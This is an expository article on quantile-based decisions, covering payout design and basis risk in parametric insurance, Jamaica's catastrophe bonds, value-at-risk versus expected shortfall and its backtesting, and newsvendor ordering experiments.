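An increasing conversion doesn't change the return period of either end of a layer, because quantiles are equivariant. If the 1-in-10-year and 1-in-50-year levels of yearly peak flow are 189.8 and 279.2, the village's damage formula, (flow/100)³ million, gives 1-in-10-year and 1-in-50-year damage levels of 6.84 million and 21.8 million.

Between the bottom and top of a layer, the payout depends on whether the contract measures flow or damage. For example, two contracts could cover the same layer with the same maximum payout, one paying in proportion to how far flow has risen through it and the other in proportion to how far damage has. Both pay nothing below the layer and the full amount above it. At a flow of 230 units, the flow contract pays 45% of the maximum. Damage at that flow is 12.2 million, so the damage contract pays 36%.

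The average payout is 4.9% of the maximum for the flow contract and 4.5% for the damage contract, so with a loading of 0.25 their premiums are 6.2% and 5.6% of the maximum. Because the cube is convex, the damage contract pays less than the flow contract at every point inside the layer, so its premium is lower.

Expected shortfall depends on the scale in the same way. *Statistical Learning of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2022) applies an increasing function to the loss inside the minimisation formula and shows that the minimiser is still the α-quantile, but the minimum becomes the expected shortfall of the transformed loss. At the 95% level, the expected shortfall of the flow is 285.9 units, which the damage formula converts to 23.4 million. The expected shortfall of the damage itself is 27.3 million, so a treasurer who converted the flow figure would understate the damage figure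 by 14%.

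## How much should an index-based policy pay?

The flow contract and the damage contract paid different amounts inside the layer, but in both cases the peak flow fully determined the village's damage. Real damage also depends on other factors. If two floods both peak at 180 units, the one that stands in the fields for three days will do more harm than the one that drains away overnight, but an insurer that pays on the peak flow has to pay the same amount for both.

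Index-based insurance, also called parametric insurance, has this limitation in exchange for faster payment. The contract names an index that anyone can check, such as rainfall at a weather station or the central pressure of a storm. It also sets a trigger (here, the range of index values that lead to a payment) and a payout function (the amount paid for each value in that range). The simplest contracts pay one fixed sum. Nobody has to inspect the damage, so the money can arrive quickly, and the policyholder gains nothing by exaggerating a loss. Some policies, like the one Reask proposes for naval bases, pay even earlier, based on a forecast.

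The mismatch between the payout and the loss is called basis risk. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, call it negative when the payout is smaller than the loss and positive when it is larger. Negative basis risk leaves the policyholder under-protected and less likely to renew, while positive basis risk raises the premium and can strain the insurer's finances.

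### The best payout under a linear penalty

Suppose a farm beside the river buys a policy whose payout depends on the peak flow, and the insurer charges 1.25 for each unit of expected payout. Each unit of loss that the payout doesn't cover costs the farm 2, because it has to borrow at a high rate. Each unit of payout beyond the loss is worth only its face value of 1.

An excess unit therefore wastes 0.25. A missing unit saves 1.25 in premium but costs 2, so the farm is worse off by 0.75. The penalty is linear in the mismatch, with c_u = 0.75 per missing unit and c_o = 0.25 per excess unit.

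Write S for the loss, θ for the index and g(θ) for the payout. The expected penalty is an average of averages:

E[L(g(θ), S)] = E[ E[L(g(θ), S) | θ] ].

The inner average holds the index fixed, and the outer one runs over the possible index values. The payout function can take a different value at each θ, so the designer can minimise the inner average separately for each. With θ fixed, g(θ) is a single number set against an uncertain loss, which is the pump problem again. The best payout is therefore a conditional quantile:

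g(θ) = the α-quantile of S given θ, with α = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

For the farm, α is 0.75. More generally, if the loading is ρ and an uncovered unit of loss costs k, then 1 − α = ρ/(k − 1). If the contract allows only one fixed payment, then by the same argument that payment should be the α-quantile of the loss over all the cases in which the policy pays.

The village can use this rule too. Suppose its damage is (flow/100)³ million times a lognormal random factor with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The factor's 0.75 quantile is 1.31. After a peak flow of 200 units, median damage is 8 million, so a policy with α = 0.75 should pay 8 × 1.31 ≈ 10.5 million.

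### When the rule pays nothing

The farm loses a crop worth 100 if the river reaches its fields, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that a peak of 180 units reaches the fields with probability 0.2. The loss is then zero with probability 0.8, which is more than 0.75, so the 0.75 quantile is zero. The policy therefore pays nothing, although the farm's average loss at this flow is 20.

The α-quantile of the loss is zero whenever the probability of no loss exceeds α, because the probability of a loss below any positive payout x then also exceeds α. If the chance of a loss is under 25% at every flow, the rule never pays the farm anything.

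At 180 units, the payout is zero for every α below 0.8 and 100 for every α above it. A partial payment is optimal only when α is exactly 0.8, where every amount from zero to 100 does equally well. If losses varied in size, other values of α could also give partial payments, but the payout would still be zero until the chance of some loss reached 1 − α.

Given the farm's costs, the policy should pay nothing at 180 units. Paying nothing has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 × 0.75 = 15, while paying the full 100 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 100 × 0.25 = 20. The difference is small, though, and it depends on the hundredth unit of uncovered loss hurting no more than the first. A farmer who could absorb a loss of 20 but not one of 100 would want some payment at 180 units.

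### Squared penalties

Maier and Scherer's definition of basis risk allows a linear penalty, but they work out the squared one. They argue that large mismatches matter more than in proportion to their size, since these are the ones that destroy a policyholder's trust or threaten the insurer. They multiply a shortfall by α and an excess by 1 − α before squaring. The best payout is then the conditional expectile of the loss given the index, at level

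γ = α²/(α² + (1 − α)²).

With α = 0.75, γ is 0.9. Expectiles balance distances, so the payout is positive wherever a loss is possible. For the farm, if p is the probability that the river reaches the fields, it is

100 × γp / (γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)),

which gives 69.2 at a flow of 180 units.

If the two weights are equal, the payout is simply the average loss given the index. For a contract with one fixed payment, Maier and Scherer show that the lowest expected penalty is then proportional to

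P(trigger) × (variance of S given a trigger) + P(no trigger) × (mean of S² given no trigger).

The first term comes from paying the wrong amount, and the second from losses that occur when the policy doesn't pay. A better payout can reduce only the first. A wider trigger reduces the second, but the policy then also pays for more events with small losses.

Unlike the quantile rule, the squared penalty requires losses with a finite variance, and even then a heavy tail can make the worst shortfalls much larger. Maier and Scherer simulate policies against cloud-computing outages for 500 imaginary companies, with outage lengths drawn from either a lognormal distribution or a lighter-tailed gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. The average mismatch is about the same for both, but the worst 1% of shortfalls are much larger under the lognormal. They recommend combining index cover with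 ordinary insurance for losses of this kind.

Like any expectile, this payout also depends on the scale used to measure the loss, a problem that a conditional quantile avoids.

### Payouts that maximise expected utility

With either penalty, someone must still decide how much worse a shortfall is than an excess. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*, choose the weight that gives the policyholder the highest expected utility after paying the premium. For a fixed payment, they prove that at most one such weight exists and give two conditions that determine whether it does. If one condition fails, the policyholder wants the lowest weight on offer or no insurance. If the other fails, the policyholder always wants a higher weight and may prefer ordinary insurance that covers the actual loss.

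One of the paper's examples shows a limitation of the expectile design. Two buyers each lose 5 or 10, with equal probability, when the policy pays, and 0 or 4 when it doesn't. The first faces a loading of 10% and takes the smallest payment available, which is just over 5. The second faces a loading of 20% and buys nothing. By the paper's own formula, a fixed payment of about 1.6 would suit the second buyer better than no insurance. No choice of weight can produce that payment, because an expectile, like a conditional quantile, always lies between the smallest and largest possible losses when the policy pays.

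They also simulate hurricane cover for a building in Florida, using storms from a catalogue of 10,000 artificial years. The policy pays on the highest wind speed within 50 kilometres, starting at 83 knots. A higher loading lowers the best weight on shortfalls, and greater risk aversion raises it. The weight also depends heavily on how losses scatter around their average at a given wind speed. For the same buyer and loading, it is 0.19 when unusually small losses form the longer tail, 0.59 when the scatter is symmetric and 0.72 when unusually large losses form the longer tail. An insurer therefore could not measure a buyer's weight once, with a questionnaire, and use it in every contract.

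Louaas and Picard (2022), in *On the design of optimal parametric insurance*, skip the penalty and look for the payout function that maximises expected utility directly. They split the loss into its average given the index, Z, and a remainder with mean zero, which is the basis risk. If the remainder is independent of the index, the best policy pays

max(Z − z₀, 0).

The deductible z₀ is zero if the premium equals the expected payout and positive if the insurer adds a loading.

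The remainder is often not independent, and its spread may grow with the severity of the event. A prudent buyer, meaning one who wants a larger financial cushion when facing more uncertainty, should then replace Z with a larger figure. For a buyer with exponential utility, risk aversion a and a normally distributed remainder with standard deviation σ(θ), that figure is

Z + aσ(θ)²/2.

The policy thus shifts payouts towards the index values that are least informative about the loss. Basis risk can still harm buyers, though. Louaas and Picard discuss a 2016 result by Daniel Clarke that the most risk-averse people may buy less index insurance than moderately risk-averse people. Index insurance makes their worst outcome worse, because they can suffer the full loss and receive nothing after paying the premium.

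### Where the designs part

The next table gives the farm's payout under each rule at four flows, each with an assumed probability that the river reaches the fields. The utility column assumes exponential utility with risk aversion of 0.01 per unit and a premium equal to the expected payout.

| Peak flow | Chance of losing 100 | 0.75 quantile | Mean | Expected utility | 0.9 expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
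| 150 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 15.9 | 50 |
| 180 | 20% | 0 | 20 | 29.5 | 69.2 |
| 200 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 52.3 | 85.7 |
| 250 | 70% | 100 | 70 | 79.0 | 95.5 |

The quantile rule pays the least at the two lower flows and the most at the two higher ones. The expectile rule pays too much at 150 units, five times the average loss, and the farm has to pay a premium to match. If the flow determined the loss exactly, every column would show the full loss.

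Under either penalty, the best payout at one index value doesn't depend on what the policy pays at the others. For an expected-utility buyer it does, because money spent on premiums to cover mild floods leaves less to cover severe ones. If the farm were certain to lose 20 at some flow, the quantile and expectile rules would both set the payout at 20, but an expected-utility buyer facing a loading might choose a deductible of 30 and receive nothing at that flow.

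The conditional quantile is therefore a good payout rule if the costs of a mismatch are proportional to its size, or if the parties can't agree on a scale for the loss. For a household or a small farm, where the last units of an uncovered loss hurt most, Louaas and Picard's design fits the aim better, but it requires a utility function and an estimate of the whole distribution of losses at each index value.

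### Quantile regression in crop insurance

An insurer has to estimate the payout function from past harvests. The usual method, least squares, estimates the average yield for each value of a weather index, whereas quantile regression can estimate a low quantile. Losses rise as yields fall, so the 0.25 quantile of yield corresponds to the 0.75 quantile of loss.

Conradt, Finger and Bokusheva (2015), in *Tailored to the extremes*, compared contracts designed with quantile regression and with least squares, using 31 years of wheat yields from Northern Kazakhstan. They measured the farmer's remaining risk by expected utility, expected shortfall and a spectral risk measure, which averages the outcomes with more weight on the bad ones. The quantile regression contracts reduced risk more on all three measures. None of these measures is a linear penalty, so quantile regression helped even farmers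 whose aim was not to minimize one.

But all three give extra weight to bad harvests, which favours a method that can concentrate on them. The record is also short. In thirty-one years at a single location, only about three harvests would fall below the 0.1 quantile, so one unusual year could move the estimate considerably.

Many farms have too few yield records to estimate how their harvest responds to rainfall. In *Bayesian quantile regression for weather index insurance design*, Dalhaus and Finger (2018) therefore started from the relationship between rainfall and county-level yields and adjusted it with each farm's own records. They tested this on drought insurance for winter wheat in Eastern Germany. The policies reduced farmers' financial exposure to drought but did not change basis risk. Dalhaus and Finger suggest trying the method on hazards that affect neighbouring farms more similarly,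 and in regions with longer county records.

These results are compatible because a better regression changes how much the policy pays at a given level of rainfall, which can move money into the years when farmers need it. But it cannot make the policy pay differently for two farms that had the same rainfall and different harvests.

### A probability trigger for floods in Jamaica

In *A Probabilistic Paradigm for the Parametric Insurance of Natural Hazards*, Figueiredo, Martina and colleagues (2018) designed a trigger that pays when the estimated probability of a loss is high enough. They tested it on floods in Jamaica between January 1998 and January 2016. The record covers 6,605 days, including 59 days of flooding from 15 damaging floods.

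Their index starts from satellite estimates of daily rainfall in 177 cells, each about 8 kilometres across. From each cell they subtract 8.4 millimetres a day for water that soaks into the ground. They then average the rest over three days, with the most weight on the latest, apply a curve that turns runoff into potential damage, and add up the cells. A logistic regression converts the total D into a probability p of a loss that day:

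ln(p/(1 − p)) = −7.277 + 0.016 × D.

To choose the threshold, they assume that the government wants $1 million on each day with a loss, that a loss day without a payout costs it $2 million, and that the insurer charges 1.15 times the expected payout. In the notation of the farm example, ρ is 0.15 and k is 2, so the policy should pay when the probability of a loss exceeds 0.15/(2 − 1) = 15%. This is the conditional quantile rule for a loss that either happens or doesn't. It pays all or nothing, which suits a contract with a fixed sum.

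Figueiredo and colleagues try each threshold on the historical record and find that 18% is best. The two figures are reasonably close, given how few loss days there are. At 18%, the government's expected cost is $14,170 a day, compared with about $17,900 without insurance and $10,300 with a perfect trigger, so the policy achieves roughly half of the possible saving. That is probably optimistic, because the model, the threshold and the test all come from the same 18 years of data.

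The risk manager who runs the trigger has different costs. Figueiredo and colleagues assume that a missed loss costs the manager $350,000 in reputation and lost business, while a false alarm costs $25,000. The manager's best threshold is 5%, but the contract can have only one threshold. They suggest choosing the one with the highest total value to both parties, or training clients to understand the model so that a miss does less damage to the manager's reputation.

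Stating the trigger as a probability makes basis risk easier to explain. If the policy pays on a day when the model gives an 18% chance of a loss, a false alarm is much more likely than a loss, and the government can know this before it signs. But the probability is an increasing function of D, so a contract with a threshold of 18% pays on the same days as one with a threshold of about 360 on D. Any advantage over a simple rainfall threshold comes from how D combines rainfall across places and days.

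### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond replaces the insurer with investors. They put up the money at the start and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a disaster meets the bond's trigger. The World Bank issued Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, for $185 million, in 2021, and described it as the first to use a grid of map areas as a trigger for tropical cyclones (World Bank, 2021). It issued a second, for $150 million, in the spring of 2024 (World Bank, 2024).

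According to Artemis, the second bond's contract divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into boxes. The payout depends on which box a storm enters and on its minimum central pressure there, because lower pressure generally means stronger winds. The smallest payout is 30% of the bond, or $45 million, and the amount rises linearly to 100%. A tiny difference in pressure at the threshold can therefore change the payout by $45 million.

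The bond covered the hurricane seasons from 2024 to 2027, according to Jamaica's Ministry of Finance. In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island and damaged homes, farms and power lines. The bond evidently paid nothing. Any payout would have been at least $45 million, and the full $150 million was still available the following year. Beryl's central pressure must have stayed above the payout level in every box it crossed.

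Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in late October 2025. On 7 November, the World Bank (2025) announced that the storm's pressure and path had met the conditions for a full payout of $150 million. The damage ran to billions of dollars, so even the full payout covered only a small part of it. Governments usually buy such cover to pay for the first weeks of a response, so it is fairer to compare the payout with the cost of those weeks.

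Beryl is a case of basis risk only if its losses were as large as those from storms for which the bond would have paid. Jamaica bought protection against very severe storms, and an ordinary policy with a high deductible might have paid nothing either. The distinction may not matter to a government short of cash, but it affects the remedy. Jamaica can buy a lower layer if the bond attached too high, but it needs a different index if pressure was a poor guide to the damage.

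### Why a new scale cannot help

Restating the index in terms closer to the damage, for example by converting central pressure into wind speed or expected loss, cannot eliminate the mismatch between payout and damage. Two storms could cross the same box with the same central pressure. One moves through quickly and does $50 million of damage. The other stalls, brings days of rain and landslides, and does $500 million. Any formula that uses only the box and the pressure gives both storms the same payout, so the gaps between payout and damage for the two storms add up to at least $450 million.

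If h is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, knowing h(θ) is the same as knowing θ. So the distribution of the loss given the index doesn't change, and neither does the best payout under a linear penalty, a squared penalty or expected utility. With a squared penalty and equal weights, for instance, the mismatch that no payout function can remove is the average variance of the loss at a given index value, which is the same on every scale. If h has flat stretches, it discards information, and basis risk stays the same or rises.

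Restating the index on a different scale changes a straight-line payout, as it did for the flow and damage contracts. The new line may fit the average loss better, but a curved payout function on the original scale would give the same payouts.

Equivariance does not help here because it applies to a function of one variable. The village could convert a quantile of flow into a quantile of damage as long as flow alone determined damage. Jamaica's loss depends on central pressure, but also on rainfall, the storm's size and speed, the tide, and what lies in the storm's path. A quantile of pressure can therefore be converted into a quantile of wind speed, if pressure determines wind speed, but not into a quantile of loss.

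Adding information can reduce basis risk. Louaas and Picard prove that when measurements are added to an existing set, the best policy built on the larger set is at least as good for every risk-averse buyer. A policy for Jamaica, for example, might use rainfall as well as pressure. But extra measurements cost money, make the contract harder to explain, and give the parties more to dispute.

In May 2026, the World Bank (2026) replaced the spent bond with one for $200 million, which attracted 25 investors, compared with 15 in 2024. *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* describes another grid with payouts from 30% to 100%, again based on central pressure. Jamaica now has more cover, but it will still receive the same amount for a fast storm and a stalled one if they cross the same box at the same pressure.

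## When does a quantile lead to a bad decision?

Jamaica's bond can fail to pay for a loss because a storm's destructiveness depends on more than its central pressure. The town renting pumps directly forecasts the quantity it has to cope with, but a quantile can still be the wrong number for it if its costs aren't linear or its forecast is poor in the upper tail. People also use quantiles for purposes the proof doesn't cover, such as measuring the risk of a portfolio or adding up the risks of several departments.

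### Costs on two scales

Spare pumps cost the town a fixed amount per unit of flow. The harm from a shortage may follow the damage instead, which rises faster than the flow. Suppose that excess capacity costs c_o per unit of flow, but a shortage costs c_u × (h(y) − h(x)), where h is an increasing function that converts flow to damage. If the town adds a unit at x, it wastes c_o with probability F(x). With probability 1 − F(x) it needs the unit and saves c_u × h′(x), where h′(x) is the extra damage per extra unit of flow. Cost and saving balance where

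F(x)/(1 − F(x)) = (c_u/c_o) × h′(x).

If h is a straight line, h′ is constant and the solution is a quantile at a level the town can calculate from its costs alone. Otherwise x appears on both sides of the equation, so the level depends on the decision and therefore on the forecast.

If the rates are 9 and 1 and h(y) = (100/3) × (y/100)³, which has a slope of 1 at a flow of 100 and 4 at a flow of 200, the town should rent 313 units, the 0.989 quantile of its forecast. That forecast has a median of 100. If the median were 50, with the same spread on the log scale, the best capacity would be 90 units, the 0.88 quantile. Using the 0.9 quantile would do little harm when the median is 50, but would raise the expected loss from 298 to 419 when it is 100.

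The marginal argument still works. Each unit of capacity is a yes-or-no decision with its own cost-loss ratio, c_o/(c_o + c_u × h′(x)), and the town should keep adding units while the probability of needing the next one exceeds that ratio. The ratio is 10% at 100 units, 2.7% at 200 and 1.1% at 313. The best capacity is therefore a Λ-quantile, a quantile whose level varies with the size of the outcome. If h′ rises very steeply, the probability can equal the ratio at several values of x, and the town has to compare them. Nobody can tell the forecaster in advance which single quantile to send, so the town needs the whole distribution.

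### Fixed costs and risk aversion

A call-out fee for renting any pumps doesn't change the best number to rent, but the town must also compare renting that number with renting none. It expects damage of 1,133 without pumps and a bill of 246 with 189.8 units, so it should pay any fee up to 887 and rent nothing if the fee is higher.

A fixed penalty for running short does move the optimum. If any shortage costs an extra lump sum A, whatever its size, the best capacity satisfies

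F(x) = α + A × f(x)/(c_u + c_o),

where f is the density of the flow. With A = 500, the town should rent 225 units, the 0.948 quantile.

Risk aversion also changes which quantile is optimal. If the town minimises the average square of its bill, because large bills hurt it disproportionately, it should rent 253 units, the 0.968 quantile. Its worst bills come from shortages, so being cautious means renting more pumps. A cautious newspaper seller orders fewer papers, because the worst days are those with few customers and many unsold papers.

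A town that knows only that its costs are roughly 9 to 1 can start from 189.8 units. But the corrections in these examples all increase the order, by as much as 65%, so it would help to find out how the harm from a shortage grows before ordering.

### What happens beyond the quantile

The town's lognormal forecast gives a 10% chance of a flow above 189.8 units. A second forecast matches it up to 189.8 units but has a much heavier tail, with a probability of 0.1 × (189.8/y)² of exceeding any higher flow y.

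| | Lognormal tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 quantile | 189.8 | 189.8 |
| Average flood above it | 246 | 380 |
| 0.99 quantile | 320 | 600 |
| Expected loss at the best capacity | 133 | 253 |

The town rents the same capacity in both cases, which is optimal under linear loss. An extra unit of capacity reduces the shortage by one unit whether the flood reaches 200 or 600. The heavier tail raises the town's expected loss, but it doesn't make the 191st unit any more likely to be needed.

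A quantile can lead to a bad decision when someone treats it as a measure of danger. A bank that limits its traders by their 99% value-at-risk (VaR) gives them a reason to sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.9%. They collect the premium, and their VaR doesn't rise however large the payout would be. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, cite this insensitivity to the size of the worst losses as a standing criticism of VaR, along with its behaviour when risks are added.

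Unlike a quantile, expected shortfall depends on the size of the losses in the tail, because it is the average loss in the worst cases. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank calculates its market-risk capital from expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, calibrated to a period of stress. For a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the 99% VaR at 2.33. The gap widens when tails are heavy. For the lognormal flood, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 327 and the 99% VaR is 320, while for the heavy-tailed flood they are 759 and 600.

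Adoption of expected shortfall has been slow. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a US proposal to replace a VaR-based measure with it. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the European Commission decided in June 2026 to delay the new framework until the end of 2029, subject to a veto within six months. The stated reason was competition with American and British banks, not doubt about expected shortfall.

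There is a statistical case for VaR, though, because expected shortfall depends on the few largest losses in the record, so a single outlier can change it a lot. Fissler and Ziegel cite authors who prefer VaR for this robustness, and others who reply that the classical idea of robustness may not suit risk measurement. The reply seems fair in banking, where risk measures are meant to capture the largest losses. But expected shortfall is also infinite when the mean loss is infinite, which may be true of the losses that Lopez and Nkameni (2025) study in *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance*. They keep the calculation finite by judging a contract by the share of the loss it pays instead of the gap in money.

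### Can anyone test an expected shortfall forecast?

Expected shortfall forecasts can be backtested, that is, checked against past outcomes, even though, as Gneiting pointed out, no loss is strictly consistent for expected shortfall alone. Some people took his point to mean that backtesting was impossible, but Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, distinguish verifying one model from ranking two. To verify a model, a tester assumes that its forecasts are right, works out how some statistic should then behave, and rejects the model if the result is too unlikely. This requires no consistent loss. To rank two models, the tester needs a score that rewards the better forecast on average, so consistency matters.

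Fissler and Ziegel proved that such scores exist for VaR and expected shortfall together, under mild conditions. For positive losses, a simple score of this kind is

S(v, e, y) = ln e + (1/e) × [v + (y − v)⁺/(1 − α)],

where v is the reported VaR, e the reported expected shortfall and y the loss that occurs. The square bracket comes from the minimisation formula, so its lowest average is the true expected shortfall, ES, reached when v is the true VaR. What remains is ln e + ES/e, which is lowest at e = ES. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting both figures truthfully.

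However, the score cannot be used to compare forecasts of expected shortfall alone. Under the town's forecast at the 95% level, the correct VaR and expected shortfall, 227.6 and 285.9, have an average score of 6.656. The correct expected shortfall with a VaR of 189.8 scores 6.714, while the correct VaR with an expected shortfall of 250 gets a better (lower) score of 6.665. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) identifies this limit of the method, which compares only joint estimates. Expectiles avoid the problem because a suitable expectile is subadditive and has its own consistent loss, but the thesis still prefers expected shortfall.

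Comparing a bank's model with a standard model can reveal faults that traditional tests miss. Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 trading days 10,000 times. Each day's return is normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes daily. An informed model uses that day's mean, while a naive model uses the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 2. When the bank uses the informed model, traditional and comparative tests both give it a green result in 87% to 94% of runs. When the bank uses the naive model and the regulator's standard is the informed one, the traditional tests still tend to accept the bank's model because it is correct given the limited information it uses, but the comparative tests show that it is inferior. A regulator could go further and approve a bank's model only if it significantly beats the standard one, as medicines agencies require of many new drugs.

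Other approaches work around the missing score. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that once the VaR is fixed, expected shortfall is an ordinary average of the losses beyond it. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests VaR at several levels at once, since expected shortfall is an average of VaRs. Using only a few levels gives a rough approximation. The town's VaRs at 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75% average 261, while its expected shortfall is 286.

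By 2026 the dispute had shifted from whether to backtest expected shortfall to how to do it. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) shows that estimation error can make even an optimal model fail a conventional backtest, and adjusts the test to account for that error. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) provides tests for when a bank reports no VaR. These tests accumulate evidence from the sizes of the tail losses, and a supervisor can stop at any time without raising the rate of false rejections. The difficulty of testing expected shortfall is therefore now a weak reason for keeping VaR.

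### Quantiles do not add

Two departments each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100 next year. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 96%. The chance that at least one of them has a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so their combined 95% VaR is 100. A finance director who added up the departments' VaRs would set aside nothing for a loss that occurs about one year in thirteen.

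Expected shortfall moves the other way. It is 80 for each department, or 160 in total, and 103.2 for the two combined.

Pooling the departments raises VaR but lowers the total cost in the reserve problem. Suppose again that each unit in reserve costs 0.05 and each uncovered unit of loss costs 1. A department on its own would pay 5 to hold 100, but its average loss is only 4, so it should hold nothing. The two departments together should hold 100, at a cost of 5 plus an average uncovered loss of 0.16. Pooling therefore cuts the total cost from 8 to 5.16. The quantile gives the right reserve both for each department alone and for the pair. The mistake is to judge the pair's reserve against the sum of the separate reserves.

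Adding daily medians leads to the same mistake in weather forecasts. If each day has a 60% chance of staying dry, the median rainfall is zero every day. Over seven independent days, the chance of some rain is 97%, so the median for the week is above zero. Adding quantiles can also overstate the quantile of the total. Suppose two independent rivers each have the town's flood distribution and their peaks add. Their 0.9 quantiles sum to 380, while the 0.9 quantile of the combined flow is about 340.

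Quantiles add when every loss is an increasing function of the same variable. If the flow Y has quantile q, and the town and the village lose h₁(Y) and h₂(Y), their total loss is also an increasing function of Y, so by equivariance its quantile is h₁(q) + h₂(q). In other cases the forecaster needs joint scenarios from a weather ensemble or a simulation, and adds the losses within each scenario before taking the quantile of the totals.

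### How far off is an estimated quantile?

So far the town has known its flood distribution exactly. Someone who estimates a quantile from n independent observations, by sorting them and reading off the value at level α, gets a standard error of approximately

√(α(1 − α)/n) / f(q).

Observations are sparse in the tail, so the density f(q) is small and the error is large. The next table gives the errors for 500 observations of the town's flood. The last column uses the costs that make each level optimal, with a rent of 1 per unit.

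| Level | True quantile | Expected observations above it | Standard error | Average added loss, as a share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 250 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 189.8 | 50 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 320 | 5 | 27 | 2.2% |

An error of 27 units adds only about 2% to the expected loss, because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. This is the best defence of estimated quantiles, but it depends on having 500 observations, which take 500 years to collect when the data are yearly peaks. With 50 years of data, the formula gives a standard error of 84 units for the 0.99 quantile and an added loss of about a fifth of the minimum. Even these figures are optimistic, because a 50-year record will often contain no flood above the 0.99 quantile.

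The town can reduce the standard error of the 0.99 quantile from 27 to 14 by assuming the distribution is lognormal and fitting a lognormal curve to the 500 observations. But the shape of the tail then comes from that assumption. The heavy-tailed forecast above matches the lognormal one up to the 0.9 quantile, yet its 0.99 quantile is 600 instead of 320.

A changing climate adds an error that collecting more old data can't remove. Suppose the median flood is now 10% higher than in the record. A flow of 320 units, which used to be exceeded in one year in 100, is now exceeded in one year in 61. If the standard deviation of the logarithm has also grown, from 0.5 to 0.55, it is exceeded in one year in 38. The town could use only the latest 30 years of data, but its estimate would then be noisier.

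### Quantile regression and calibration

Quantile regression lets the quantile vary with time or any other variable. Koenker and Bassett's method fits the line a + bx with the lowest total linear loss. By the marginal argument, a fraction of about α of the points lies below this line. With no explanatory variable, the result is the ordinary sample quantile.

The lines for different levels need not be parallel. If snow in the mountains makes large floods much larger but barely affects ordinary ones, the 0.9 line will be steeper than the median line. Lines fitted separately can also cross, which puts the estimated 0.9 quantile below the estimated median for some amounts of snow. An increasing transformation of the flow transforms its true quantiles in the same way, but a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the flow becomes a curve when the town converts it back, so the choice of scale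 affects the estimate.

Recent forecasting models minimise the same loss over many time series. Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, was trained this way at 21 quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99. Such a model can draw on far more data than one river provides. But even if it is well calibrated on average across many series, its upper quantiles can be too low for this river, and anyone who needs the 0.995 quantile has to extrapolate.

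The basic calibration check is to count how often outcomes exceed the forecast quantile. The Basel Committee applies this check to VaR, even though capital depends on expected shortfall. A supervisor counts the days out of the last 250 on which the bank's loss exceeded its 99% VaR. Up to four days put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone.

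A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions and has an 11% chance of five or more. A model whose "99%" figure is really the 98% quantile averages twice as many exceptions, yet it stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The limit is even looser for a single trading desk, which loses the right to use its model only after more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. A year of data can catch a very bad model at these levels, but not a moderately bad one.

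Counting exceptions also ignores their timing. If they all fall in one fortnight, the share for the year may match the target exactly even though the forecasts were useless when the bank most needed them. The tester should therefore check whether anything known beforehand predicted the exceptions. Lower quantile levels are easier to check, but a bank or town learns little about its 0.99 quantile by testing its median.

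### People who know the odds and order too close to the average

Even when people know the distribution and the exact costs, they tend to choose a number other than the optimal quantile. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes experiments by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) in which participants ordered stock for two products. The high-profit product costs 3 francs and sells for 12, so the critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 225 units. For the low-profit product, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75. On average, participants ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one.

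With demand spread evenly from 1 to 300, the average is about 150. Ordering 150 of the high-profit product gives an expected profit of about 900 francs, against a maximum of 1,012. Ordering 150 of the low-profit product, which costs 9 francs, gives an expected profit of roughly zero, against a maximum of 112. Ordering the average lowers expected profit by about 112 francs for either product, but for the low-profit product that is roughly all the profit available.

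Later researchers call this the pull-to-centre effect. *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025) describes it as well documented, citing experiments by Bostian and colleagues (2008) and Ho and colleagues (2010). The paper adopts the effect as a hypothesis for a market where sellers also set prices. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because a risk-averse seller would order less of both products.

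*Construal Level and Cognitive Reflection in Newsvendor Games* (2025) lists two common explanations. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike any mismatch between the order and the demand. The second idea fits the theory of this topic neatly. Suppose a person feels an extra cost r for every unit of mismatch, in either direction. The level becomes

(c_u + r)/(c_u + c_o + 2r),

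which moves towards one half as r grows. With r = 6 francs, the best orders are 187.5 and 112.5 instead of 225 and 75. Such a person is still choosing a quantile, at costs that the experimenter didn't intend. Plain carelessness would look similar, though. An order of 225 is near the top of the range, so random errors have more room below it than above, and they pull the average order down. Most of the studies report only averages, which makes it hard to tell a group that leans towards the centre from a mixture of good and erratic decision makers.

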